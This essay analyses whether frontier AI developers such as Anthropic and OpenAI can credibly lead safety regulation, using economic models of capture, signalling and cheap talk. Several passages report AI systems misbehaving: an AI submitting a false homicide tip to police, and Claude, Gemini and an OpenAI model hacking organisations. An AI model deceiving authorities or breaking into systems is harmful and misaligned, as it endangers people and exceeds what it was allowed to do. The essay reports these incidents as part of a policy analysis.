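# Can frontier AI developers credibly lead safety regulation?

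## What the question asks and how the answer can be judged

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also help shape the rules for those systems, and in December 2026 several of them are asking for binding law. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline of legislation for his own industry. Within hours Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for limits on how capable "superintelligence", meaning AI beyond the human level, becomes relative to people. Both companies intend to keep developing AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's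 council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and startups cannot, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Federal oversight in the United States rests largely on voluntary commitments, chiefly the White House Accord, which six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Lawmakers have not agreed on what a statute should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

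Whether frontier AI developers can credibly lead safety regulation depends on what "lead" and "credibly" mean. A company may deserve belief when it reports a danger in its own product, but much less when it judges its own conduct.

### Position and motive

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Its business depends on capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, as distinct from safety research, which aims to make them safe. The two are hard to separate in practice. Amodei wants a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Whoever decides what counts as safety work under such a rule also decides how much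 research the rule blocks.

A company or government has a dual role when it advances AI and also shapes the rules that limit it. Trump, who signed the accord, regards the industry as an engine of the American stock market, according to AP. Anthropic took on its dual role deliberately. Amodei argues that a leading company can move its competitors towards better practices, for example by attracting recruits who care about them, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a company which races to set an example induces others to race too, and that this is a poor trade if the example falls short.

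A party has a conflict of interest when its private stake could bias a judgement that others expect it to make for them. The conflict comes from the party's position, so a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case without anyone having to show that she would rule dishonestly. Anthropic became a public company in November 2026 in the largest initial share offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, so Amodei is proposing rules that could affect the value of his own firm. He would have this conflict even if every word of his essay were sincere. Amodei (2026) himself warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

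Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, treats the two matters separately for most of his critique of that first essay. He believes that Amodei means what he writes, but still argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He is less convincing when he infers from the planned share offering that Amodei puts commercial ambition ahead of his concern. A company that needs capital to stay at the frontier might well go public whether or not its chief executive was worried, so the offering is little evidence of Amodei's motives. It does show that he has a stake, which is reason enough to check his claims.

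### Six roles that "lead" can cover

The word "lead" covers at least six roles, which differ in how much the developer leaves for others to decide.

| Role | What the developer does | What outsiders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | Reports what its models can do and how they fail | Discount the report or look for another source |
| Proposing rules | States publicly which rules it wants | Ignore or amend the proposal |
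| Drafting legal text | Writes the definitions, thresholds and exemptions | Rewrite the text, if they see what the wording does |
| Setting technical standards | Picks the measurement or procedure that counts | Contest it, if they have the expertise |
| Choosing or paying the evaluators | Selects, funds or can dismiss the testers | Read the findings, so far as anyone publishes them |
| Judging compliance | Decides whether it has met the rule | Very little, unless a court or agency can reopen the decision |

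Hardly anyone would stop developers from supplying information. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power but alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. People without access to the models could not have given that warning. For this reason, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) accept in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence on US AI policy, that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable.

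Drafting legislation gives a developer more power than making a public proposal does, because the effect of a clause can be hard to see. In October Sacks alleged that an "Anthropic-written" safety bill was circulating in Congress. The bill would treat models as frontier systems if their training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) offers no evidence of authorship beyond the post by Sacks, who is an opponent. Whoever wrote the bill, he is right that if computing gets cheaper and the threshold stays fixed, companies well behind the frontier will eventually cross it.

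Setting technical standards gives a developer similar power. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI regards perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as the most promising basis for capability thresholds when combined with other evaluations. Even if OpenAI is right, perplexity depends on the test text, so somebody has to choose both the text and the threshold. A developer that makes those choices can know in advance where its own models fall.

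Amodei has committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company with nearly the same access as employees. Karpf asks who pays their salaries. If Anthropic's funders pay them well, the evaluators depend on the people they are meant to check, and if they earn a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn, they will sooner or later apply for jobs there. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but only Anthropic would judge when that condition had been met.

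The ranking is rough. If only the developer knows what its models can do, it may influence a law more by choosing what to disclose than by drafting a clause that hostile lawyers will read closely.

### Three tests of credibility

The first test is whether the party's statements are informative, meaning that the party would be less likely to make them if they were false. The measure is the probability that the party would make a statement if it were true, divided by the probability that the party would make it if it were false. If a developer would warn of danger in either case, because warnings impress investors or burden rivals, this ratio is one and the warning should not change anyone's beliefs. If the ratio is three, a listener who thought the statement 50 per cent likely to be true should now think it 75 per cent likely. A conflict of interest usually moves the ratio towards one, but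 not necessarily all the way.

A separate test is whether the party's promises bind, either because someone else can enforce them or because breaking them would leave the party worse off than keeping them. The federal government does little to enforce such promises. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within the Commerce Department, gained early access to new models through voluntary agreements announced in May 2026, according to the accounting firm EY. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump's executive order of 2 June also makes review voluntary, letting companies submit their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release.

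The government has sometimes forced developers to act. In June, the Commerce Department invoked export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House declared that reporting such incidents was "not optional". Officials can act against a developer when they want to, but doing so case by case, and lifting restrictions within weeks after negotiating, does little to make a company's standing promises dependable.

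The third test is whether affected outsiders have reason to accept the process as fair. These outsiders include small companies that would have to comply and members of the public whom an accident could harm. The test depends on whether they could see the evidence, object before the decision and appeal to someone without a stake in it, not on how popular the process is. People are unlikely to agree on a rule's substance. Sacks thinks Amodei's plan would burden too many companies, while Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw superintelligence permanently, thinks slowing its development is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). No rule will satisfy both men, so any reason they share for accepting one must come from how it was made.

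A company can pass one test and fail another with the same policy. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) points out that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on future models, whereas Amodei asks for a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed its next system's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. That delay puts the company at a serious disadvantage if, as Amodei says, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It therefore gives outsiders some reason to think his stated worry is real, although they would need to see the company's plans to rule out other reasons for the delay.

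The same measures fail the second test. Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI, so Anthropic can end the 14-day wait whenever it likes. The gap between 14 days and 60 does not prove hypocrisy, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would hold them back too. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reproduces passages in which OpenAI gives much the same reason for wanting shared standards. Still, anyone counting on a 60-day wait needs the statute.

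### What regulatory capture means

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. Some mechanisms are direct, such as lobbying, donations, the movement of staff between government and industry, and control over the information policymakers see. Others work through intermediaries, including academics, the media and private standard-setters. Capture may affect a policy's content, its enforcement or the design of the institutions that carry it out.

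Both halves of the definition are necessary. Successful lobbying for a rule that benefits the public isn't capture, and neither is a bad law that legislators write without industry's help. The first half is also hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. In 17 interviews with policy experts, Wei and colleagues found 14 distinct goals for regulation. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to say which goal the outcome damages.

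Capture can shut out rivals or weaken rules. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of the first kind in 1971, arguing that established companies welcome strict requirements, such as licences, because these keep newcomers out. Sacks has this in mind when he objects that large labs can absorb fixed costs. Later scholars added the opposite case, in which companies obtain weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI still use the term only in Stigler's sense.

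Exclusion and weakening require different evidence. To show exclusion, one must establish whom a rule covers, how much compliance costs a small company relative to a large one, and whether compliance improves safety. On coverage, Amodei replies that his law should apply only to frontier companies. To show weakening, one must compare successive drafts, find out who asked for each deletion, and examine enforcement, because a strict law is also weak if the regulator does not enforce it. A single law can do both if it requires costly paperwork but sets a low safety standard, which would burden newcomers and barely constrain the companies already at the frontier.

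Influence alone does not prove regulatory capture. A developer might support a rule because it protects the public and spares cautious companies a disadvantage, or because it hurts competitors, and the lobbying could look the same in either case. Accusations of capture need the same scrutiny. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of them, particularly those made by companies that seem to benefit from the accusation.

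### The order of the checks

Someone judging a particular developer or a government in a dual role can apply the checks in this order, starting with those that rest mostly on public facts and moving to those that need more inference.

1. Identify the role that the party has or wants. If it only supplies information, its statements must inform. If it asks others to rely on its restraint, its promises must also bind. If it drafts text, sets standards, picks evaluators or judges compliance, it holds power over other people, and the process must be one that they have reason to accept.
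2. Establish what the party stands to gain or lose from the rule, compared with its rivals. This requires no view about its sincerity.
3. Ask whether the party would have said the same thing if it were false.
4. Find out who can enforce its promises, and whether it can withdraw them on its own.
5. Check whether affected outsiders could see the evidence, object and appeal.
6. Only then consider capture. Name the outcome, the public goal that it harms and the influence that produced it.

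Capture comes last because it can only be judged by an outcome. Congress has not enacted Amodei's plan, so Sacks's charge against it is still a prediction. But the lack of a federal statute is already an outcome, and researchers can investigate who worked to bring it about.

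## What a developer gains and loses from safety rules

A developer's stake in a safety rule is how much the rule changes its expected profit. An estimate has to include compliance costs, sales lost to delay, the effect on rivals, any change in the developer's legal liability, trust gained from customers and governments, and losses avoided if the rule prevents a catastrophe.

How much a safety rule costs a developer depends on what the developer would have done without it. If it already spends $20 million a year on outside testing, a law requiring the same testing costs it nothing extra, while a rival that does no testing would have to pay the full $20 million. A careful company therefore has a commercial reason to want its own practices made compulsory, even when those practices are good.

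A developer's shareholders can lose no more in a catastrophe than their shares are worth. The price in Anthropic's November share offering valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If one of its models had a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm to the public would be $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss would be at most about $11 billion. A company that cared only about profit would therefore spend too little on preventing the damage, even if the courts held it fully liable. This calculation leaves out the harm that the company's managers would suffer personally. A rival's accident could also hurt the company by turning the public against the whole industry, and a rule that binds the rival is one of the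 few protections against that.

### Three theories of why companies support regulation

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, control over substitute and complementary products (butter producers, for instance, wanted to suppress margarine), and fixed prices. Industries often succeed because a rule can be worth a great deal to a few companies, which organise to get it, while costing each voter too little for them to organise against it. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He found looser limits where farmers relied more on trucks and where railways competed less with trucks.

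In AI, a licence would control entry, and restrictions on models that anyone can download would control a substitute. But Stigler also thought that regulation has disadvantages for an industry. Small companies have more influence over political decisions than their market share would give them, and public procedures are slow and let outsiders take part. A developer that asks for a regulator therefore cannot be sure of controlling it.

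Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs. A company that tries to ruin rivals by cutting prices must lose money now and hope to recover it later. If it raises their costs instead, they cut output or raise prices at once. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant company facing many smaller ones gains if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. For example, if a rule adds 10 cents to the dominant company's cost per unit and a dollar to everyone else's, and the market price rises by 30 cents, the dominant company makes 20 cents more on every unit. The theory applies only when the burdened companies compete with the dominant one, so a dominant company gains nothing from burdening a start-up in a different market.

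Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules can win wide support. Baptists backed laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers gained because the closures removed their legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public. The two groups didn't have to deceive each other or even talk.

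In AI, the same company may campaign for safety rules for both moral and commercial reasons. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, thinks that developers who call for a slowdown have both safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Yandle's theory suggests looking at the clauses where these two motives would lead to different demands. Someone worried about dangerous models wants strict enforcement against the largest developers, including the one that is lobbying, but such enforcement isn't needed to protect market share if the rule keeps competitors out.

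### What a fixed cost does to large and small developers

Suppose, for illustration, that testing, reports and security under a new law cost every covered developer $20 million a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes a revenue figure of about $35 billion for the year to September 2026 from Anthropic's prospectus.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
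| Anthropic | About $35 billion | 0.06% |
| Company just above a $500 million threshold | $500 million | 4% |
| Small company that the law covers | $100 million | 20% |
| Small company that the law exempts | $100 million | 0% |

If Anthropic kept taking in $16.96 billion a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, the rule would cost it only 0.03 per cent of annual revenue. A small gain in sales could also make the rule profitable. If half of each extra dollar of sales were profit, taking $40 million of sales from weakened rivals, or about 0.1 per cent of revenue, would cover the cost.

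An exemption protects start-ups but shifts the disadvantage to the company just above the exemption threshold, which pays about 70 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic does. A company of that size is also more likely than a start-up to compete with Anthropic, so under Salop and Scheffman's theory it is the company a leader would most want to burden.

For a large developer, delay matters far more than paperwork. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned the $20 million fixed cost in less than three hours. If a 30-day queue for testing cost the company 5 per cent of a month's revenue, it would lose about $276 million, nearly 14 times the fixed cost. An assessment of how a law affects a frontier company should therefore start with the law's waiting periods.

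Anthropic's position on regulation has changed as its revenue has grown. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so early laws might have created pointless compliance work. Anthropic therefore backed transparency at first. Its revenue in 2024 was $386 million, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, so a $20 million cost would have taken about 5 per cent of it. Such a cost is now trivial for Anthropic, and the company supports compulsory testing. Both Stigler's theory and Amodei's explanation predict this change, and the timing alone cannot show which is right because the models became more dangerous over the same years that Anthropic's revenue grew.

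### Why a selfish developer might want a binding law

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or push on with more capable models. In the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A pushes on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by pushing on and 3 by holding back. If B pushes on, A gets 1 by pushing on and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by pushing on whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both push on and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

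Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that pushes on. Against a rival that holds back, pushing on yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from holding back. Against a rival that pushes on, it yields −1, which is less than the 0 from holding back. Each developer now does better by holding back, and each ends up with 3. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect. So a developer with no concern for the public could sincerely want the law and still refuse to hold back alone.

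Anthropic has described its position to investors in much the same terms. It warned in its prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without similar restraints, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the industry does too. Anthropic recently delayed training a new model by six weeks, which is slightly more restraint than the game predicts. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

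The result depends on the two developers being equal. Suppose instead that a slowdown would preserve the current ranking, so mutual restraint is worth 5 to the leader and only 0.5 to the follower. The follower would rather keep racing, which is worth 1. If the law passed anyway, a penalty of 2 would not deter the follower, because racing while the leader held back would still leave it with 2 after the penalty. The penalty would have to exceed 3.5. Karpf argued in September that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slower pace, which would make it the leader in this example. Its lead has since looked less secure, as the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

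A foreign rival outside the law changes the calculation again, because it can push on without penalty and does so. The domestic developer then gets 0 if it holds back and −1 if it pushes on, whereas it would have got 1 without the law. It would have good reason to oppose the law unless the government could also slow the foreign rival. Amodei accordingly wants the United States to keep its export controls and seek coordination with China on safety. He estimates that American developers rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. One waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of such a lead if it delayed the Americans for its full length and the Chinese did not wait.

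Weak enforcement restores the incentive to race, even between equally matched developers. If the penalty is 2 and the government catches only 40 per cent of violations, the expected penalty is 0.8. A developer that pushes on against a cautious rival can then expect a payoff of 3.2, compared with 3 if it is cautious too. To remove this incentive, the government has to catch more than half of violations.

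A more basic limit is that the payoffs count only the developers' own gains and losses. The same table describes companies that would like to fix prices, since each gains if all keep prices high but is tempted to undercut the others. A law that frees developers from a race could serve the public by preventing accidents, but it could also let them spend less on research and charge customers more. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the industry's safety views are sincere, but warns in Tom's Hardware against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". The same worry applies to the proposed antitrust exemption for safety agreements between developers.

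### Small companies and the thresholds

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for more than a year. In October 2025 he said it was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups. In August 2026, Freedom Bunker recounts, he objected to proposals for an industry-linked body that would test models before release, calling it "a DMV for AI" after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that when rules are made for companies with large legal teams, established companies get to write them and keep newcomers out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an openly partisan attack, adds that the outside evaluators would have ties to Anthropic.

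Anthropic replies that the laws it supports exempt small developers. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), proposed in June, would cover only developers that build models needing more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train, and only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt, however much computing it used. Anthropic's own revenue in 2024 was below the threshold, though its research spending might have been high enough for the rules to cover it.

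California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also reserves its heaviest duties for large companies, specifically developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. Anthropic's reply therefore holds for its own framework and for most of the burden in California, but a law with only a computing threshold would not give small companies the same protection.

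Few small companies are near the frontier for now. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems and that a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. That could change if dangerous models became cheap to train. Anthropic accepts that the computing needed may fall and suggests that a threshold based on capability might eventually make sense. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, so such a threshold would close a gap in safety. But it could also cover small companies that the revenue test exempts, and exempting them is a good way to protect competition.

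Sacks's complaint about testing queues is hard to reconcile with his complaint about regulatory capture. If only frontier developers must submit models for testing, an exempt start-up can release its product while they wait. To support the charge of capture, he would have to show that the largest companies can survive a delay that would ruin a mid-sized challenger. This is plausible, given that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

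Some proposals are not yet detailed enough to check in this way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework specified preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws, far more fully than thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Until someone writes those parts, nobody can calculate what the framework would cost a small company.

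Parts of Anthropic's framework would cost Anthropic more than its smaller rivals. Penalties would grow with a company's global revenue. Compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits, and federal law would displace state law only in the functions that Congress had chosen to regulate strictly. In passages of his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei likewise opposes any weakening of liability and wants states to be free to go further in most areas. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for these clauses, although they burden it little unless Congress enacts them.

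### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are now serious competitors to closed models. Research institutes and companies estimate that they trail the best closed models by about four months. Yeni Şafak reports that the Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for its Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. At Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13 per cent in April, though Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending.

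OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Loke finds it "very suspicious timing" that developers ask for a slower pace just as these models undercut them on price. The exemption for small companies does not answer this objection, because the companies that train leading open models may be too large to qualify. Under Anthropic's framework, a regulator could in extreme cases order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. A developer that keeps its weights private can comply by limiting access to its servers, but one that has published them cannot take back the copies. If developers stopped publishing weights to avoid that liability, start-ups that build products on open models could also suffer, even if the rules did not cover them.

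But the freedom to copy and alter open models also supports the safety case. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, points out that people already distribute versions of open models from which they have removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Once such a version is public, misuse is hard to prevent. The same freedom makes open models cheap competition, so a rule aimed at the danger will also hurt a competitor, even if the people who wrote it have no commercial motive. A fair rule would at least set the same capability threshold for open and closed models, and let a developer publish the weights of any model that testers found safe enough to release permanently.

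Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes to test Amodei's sincerity by asking him to support a law that would hurt Anthropic by requiring companies to release open weights for any model they offer to the public. It is sensible to ask whether a developer supports rules that hurt it, but this rule is a bad test. Someone who believed that the next model could help to build a biological weapon would refuse to publish its weights, and so would someone who only wanted to protect profits. An outsider would learn more from whether a developer supports penalties that rise with revenue.

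### What going public changes for Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, gave outsiders their best view yet of how a frontier developer makes money. More than 80 per cent of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic has no advertising or cloud business to support it between model releases. Mowshowitz reads the filing as placing recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, at the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A legal limit on that process would therefore restrict something the company says its future depends on. For the same reason, Anthropic has much to lose from holding back if its rivals do not.

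Anthropic's spending commitments add to the pressure. It has promised about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. To meet these commitments, the company needs to keep selling new models or raising money.

Anthropic also warned investors about the danger. Nearly a third of its IPO filing's 335 pages concern risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies going public often disclose long lists of risks, which help protect them if investors later sue. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems of controlling AI as ordinary technical ones. Anthropic has reason to present itself as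 a normal company in a prospectus for shareholders and to stress the danger in an essay for legislators.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day. The new shareholders cannot vote the founders out, because the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, though by Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees together can overrule it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The founders have the votes to keep that promise, but the voting structure gives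 the public no way to enforce it.

Shareholders can still apply pressure by selling. The consultancy Forrester, in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, expects that the listing will also make Anthropic need predictable growth and profit. Each co-founder planned to keep shares worth more than $18 billion at the top of the initial price range. If news of a delay cut the share price by 10 per cent, each would lose about $1.8 billion on paper, 90 times the whole company's compliance bill in the earlier example. Apart from shares sold in the offering, most existing holders cannot sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders for up to a year. During those months, while Congress considers whether to slow the industry down, the people who run Anthropic have a large personal interest in the share price when they can sell.

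## When an interested developer's warnings and commitments can be believed

A developer with a stake in a safety rule may still know more than anyone else about the danger it addresses. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed how much a listener can learn from such an expert through cheap talk, meaning statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that the listener cannot check. An expert who wants a somewhat different decision than the listener does can still convey some information, but only in vague terms, which become vaguer as their preferences diverge.

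### How bias blurs a warning

Suppose a model's danger is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. A legislator chooses the strictness of a rule on the same scale and wants it to equal the danger. The developer wants the rule to exceed the danger by an amount b, perhaps because it would burden rivals more than itself. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the rule it wants.

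Suppose b is 0.1. If the legislator believed the reported numbers, a developer whose model had a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the rule it wanted. A legislator who foresaw this would subtract 0.1, the developer would add more to compensate, and soon the legislator could learn nothing from the numbers.

The developer can still be believed if it gives only one of two vague reports, "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. After "low" the legislator sets the rule at 0.15, the middle of that range, and after "high" at 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the developer wants a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference. With less danger it prefers the rule that follows "low", and with more it prefers the rule that follows "high", so it never gains by lying. By the same reasoning, the dividing line for other small biases is 0.5 − 2b. When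 b reaches 0.25 the line falls to zero, so the developer says "high" whatever it knows and the legislator learns nothing.

| Developer's bias (b) | Most reports it can credibly distinguish | Share of the legislator's expected loss that they remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

These are the best possible results. There is always another outcome in which the legislator ignores every report, so the developer has no reason to make them accurate.

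If a developer instead wants the rule to be 0.1 more lenient, the dividing line moves to 0.7, and "high" now means a danger between 0.7 and 1. The legislator therefore learns more from the same warning when it comes from a company that would rather avoid regulation. But Crawford and Sobel assume that the listener knows the expert's bias, and people disagree even about whether Anthropic is biased toward stricter or looser rules. Anthropic would gain from a strict rule that hampered its rivals but lose from one that delayed its own models.

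In this example, more precise reports from the developer reduce its own expected loss by as much as the legislator's. So before it knew how dangerous its next model would be, even a selfish developer would want a way to prove it was telling the truth.

### Ways to learn more from a biased expert

Legislators can learn much more from evidence that an expert can hide but not forge than from claims that can't be verified. Paul Milgrom showed why in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), using the example of a seller who knows a product's quality. Buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding something, so sellers with the best products show their evidence. Buyers then think worse of those who remain silent, which gives the next best a reason to show theirs, and so on until only the worst stay silent. By this logic, a legislator should treat a missing test result as a bad one.

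The argument fails if the seller might lack the evidence or have an innocent reason to withhold it. AI developers often have such a reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied the pace of Anthropic's progress from August to October. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay on the company's warnings, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers cannot tell whether the redacted evidence would help malicious actors, help competitors or embarrass Anthropic.

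A legislator can also consult a second expert. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan found in *A Model of Expertise* (2001) that this doesn't help if both experts lean the same way, because the less biased one would have conveyed as much alone. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both helps, and a chance for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. When Amodei and OpenAI both called for limits on 30 November, Tech Trenches described "a chorus". The theory supports that reaction to the extent that both companies would profit from the same rules. Agreement from a developer that opposed regulation and had tested the same models would be much stronger evidence. A critic such as Sacks leans the opposite way, but Krishna and Morgan's result requires both experts to know the facts, and most critics of the developers cannot test unreleased models.

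A statement can be credible because it damages the person making it. American courts admit some second-hand statements that they would otherwise exclude, on the ground that people rarely say things that damage themselves unless they believe them. A general warning that AI could be catastrophic does little damage to a developer, since it also implies that the product is powerful. Admitting a particular failure does more damage and is therefore more credible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google revealed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic deserves more credit for its disclosure, although it came nine days after OpenAI admitted that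 its AI had broken into the software company Hugging Face, when the risk of discovery had presumably risen.

Amodei claims that his policy proposals also go against his company's interest. He wrote in August that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026). But a rule that slows every frontier company equally could benefit whichever one is ahead, so such a proposal goes against Anthropic's interest only if Anthropic would lose ground to its rivals.

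The blog Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that Anthropic's warnings keep coinciding with product launches and fundraising. One of the company's co-founders helped write an essay on AI that builds AI three days after Anthropic filed confidentially for its share offering, and Amodei announced the training delay eleven days after the shares began trading. The blog concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic launched a model or took a step towards its listing in most months of that period, so a warning published on a random day would often have fallen close to one of these events. The timing is therefore very weak evidence about whether the warnings are true.

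### What a costly act can prove

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how actions can convey information that words alone cannot. Employers who cannot observe ability may infer it from a degree, even one that teaches nothing useful, if less able people find it harder to earn. A difficult or expensive degree still does not help employers distinguish more able workers from less able ones if both would get it.

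Suppose a cautious developer and a reckless one could each delay a model by six weeks at a cost of $500 million. The cautious one values the extra safety work at $200 million, and the reckless one values it at nothing. If a delay earns public trust worth $400 million, the cautious developer gains $100 million overall by delaying and the reckless one loses $100 million, so only the cautious one delays. If the trust is worth $600 million, both delay, and the public can't tell from the delay which one is cautious. Cautious acts are therefore weaker evidence of real caution when a developer gains more by looking cautious.

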